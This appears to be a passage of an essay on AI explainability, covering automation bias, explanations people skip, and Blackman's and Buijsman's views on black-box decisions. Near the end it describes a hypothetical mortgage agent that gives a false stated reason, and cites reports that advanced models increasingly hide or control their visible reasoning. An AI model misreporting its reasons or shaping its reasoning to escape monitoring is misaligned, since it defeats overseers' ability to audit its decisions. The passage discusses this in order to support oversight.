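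Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake. In a study of 181 recruiters who each evaluated 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the task and clicked less, so they had probably stopped checking its advice. A hospital could have the same problem if its doctors came to trust an excellent system and no longer caught its mistakes.

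Explanations don't reliably fix this. In several experiments, people saw which inputs had mattered most, or how different inputs would have changed the result, but their decisions improved little or not at all. Buijsman replies that these explanations hadn't helped people understand the systems, since people still couldn't predict what the systems would do. His reply is plausible, though it also lets him set aside much of the evidence against him. A few studies do support him, finding that explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check reduced blind reliance and improved results.

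Blackman accepts that if a black box still leads to better final decisions despite these problems, nobody can object to it on the grounds of results. He recommends using it for a different task, so that people can explain the decision without explaining the system. For example, a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already know how to read.

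In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI examined each woman's scan independently, and either could send her for further tests. This detected more cancers and saved radiologists' time. In the invented hospital, this arrangement would make the choice of model much less important. If a radiologist working alone would miss 10% of the cancers, and the radiologist and the AI made their mistakes independently, together they would miss five patients with the black box and eight with the interpretable model, so the gap would shrink from 30 to three. Real mistakes overlap more than that, because some tumors are hard for anyone to see.

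Buijsman's other example is a health insurer that lets an AI approve straightforward claims but not reject any. The AI passes the doubtful ones to employees, who decide without its help and can explain each rejection. A bank could handle mortgages the same way, and every refused applicant would get her reasons from the person who refused her. That would show applicants much of the respect Blackman asks for, even though the AI would still be a black box.

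It wouldn't fully satisfy his demand to know the rules. If the AI approved most men at once and sent similar women to wait for a human decision, the unfairness would be in the part of the process that nobody had to explain. To find it, the bank would have to compare how the AI treated different groups. The sepsis system has a similar weakness, because a doctor might never order the decisive test if the system didn't suggest it.

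### Explanations nobody looks at

Companies can also produce explanations that their own staff ignore. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes two experiments on this that the economist Alex Chan reported in a December 2025 working paper. In the main one, participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when Chan offered one.

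Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid. They were more likely than the others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants with no stake in repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared. They seem to have been avoiding learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory.

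The second experiment left fairness out. Participants considered a borrower whom an AI had labeled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since anyone who learned that the gap had caused the rating would know not to trust the rating. But participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation. They offered 23.7% more only after Chan had led them through the logic.

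These participants were role-playing, and a real loan officer who has to give a customer specific reasons can't ignore the explanations so easily. Still, a bank could have a sound explanation on file for every refusal without its staff ever reading one. Blackman tells The Responsible Business Podcast that companies should measure whether employees know about their ethics programs, understand them and follow them, because some companies "roll out" a program by sending an email. A bank could also count how often its loan officers open the explanations, and it should look at how it pays those officers.

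### Chatbots and agents

Most of Blackman's examples involve a model that does one job, such as scoring mortgage applications. A chatbot accepts almost any request, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) may also send messages or change records. Nobody can write down the rules of the game for every conversation a chatbot might have. The stakes can also change within minutes, such as when someone asks for help with an email and then mentions chest pain. Blackman's test of how much is at stake still works, but a company has to apply it to each use rather than to the system as a whole.

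Blackman's argument from respect applies more easily to AI agents. If an agent cancels someone's insurance, she has as much reason to ask why as if a simpler program had done it.

Blackman's second book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*, has chapters on generative AI and on agents. He introduces it on his podcast as an account of why the standard approach to responsible AI "is broken". On Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz (*Unscripted with Reid Blackman*, 2026), he objects that companies take a year or more to pass policies that are obsolete on arrival and rarely change what anyone does. He was more optimistic on The Responsible Business Podcast, where he said a multinational could set up a robust program in about a year. He now wants teams from across a company to name the specific bad outcomes a given agent might cause, then work out what they need to prevent those outcomes.

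Such a team would ask for an explanation where it helped prevent one of those outcomes. Suppose a bank fears that an agent handling mortgage applications will wrongly refuse thousands of people before anyone notices. The team could let the agent collect documents and answer questions, but leave the decision to a formula that staff can read, so that the bank could explain every refusal even though the agent was still a black box.

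It is unclear whether anyone can explain the agent itself. In June 2025 Blackman released a podcast episode called "Accuracy Isn't Enough" with Will Landecker, who runs a company called Accountable Algorithm. Landecker explained why developers should aim for more than accuracy, and the two discussed whether explainability is important and whether it is even possible.

Many chatbots and agents now write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is an unreliable local explanation, because the black box that produces it may reach its answer in some other way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how people's ability to oversee AI might weaken. The institute also reports, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems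 without any visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

An agent might write that it refused an applicant because of her repayments when her postcode was the deciding factor. The bank could check by submitting the same application many times with different postcodes. If the agent's decisions changed with the postcode, its stated reason was incomplete or false.

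The institute still considers written reasoning useful for spotting dangerous behavior and says other methods can't yet fully replace it. But a company investigating what an agent did to a customer should start with a record of the agent's actions, such as which files it opened and what it changed, and compare the agent's written reasons with that record.
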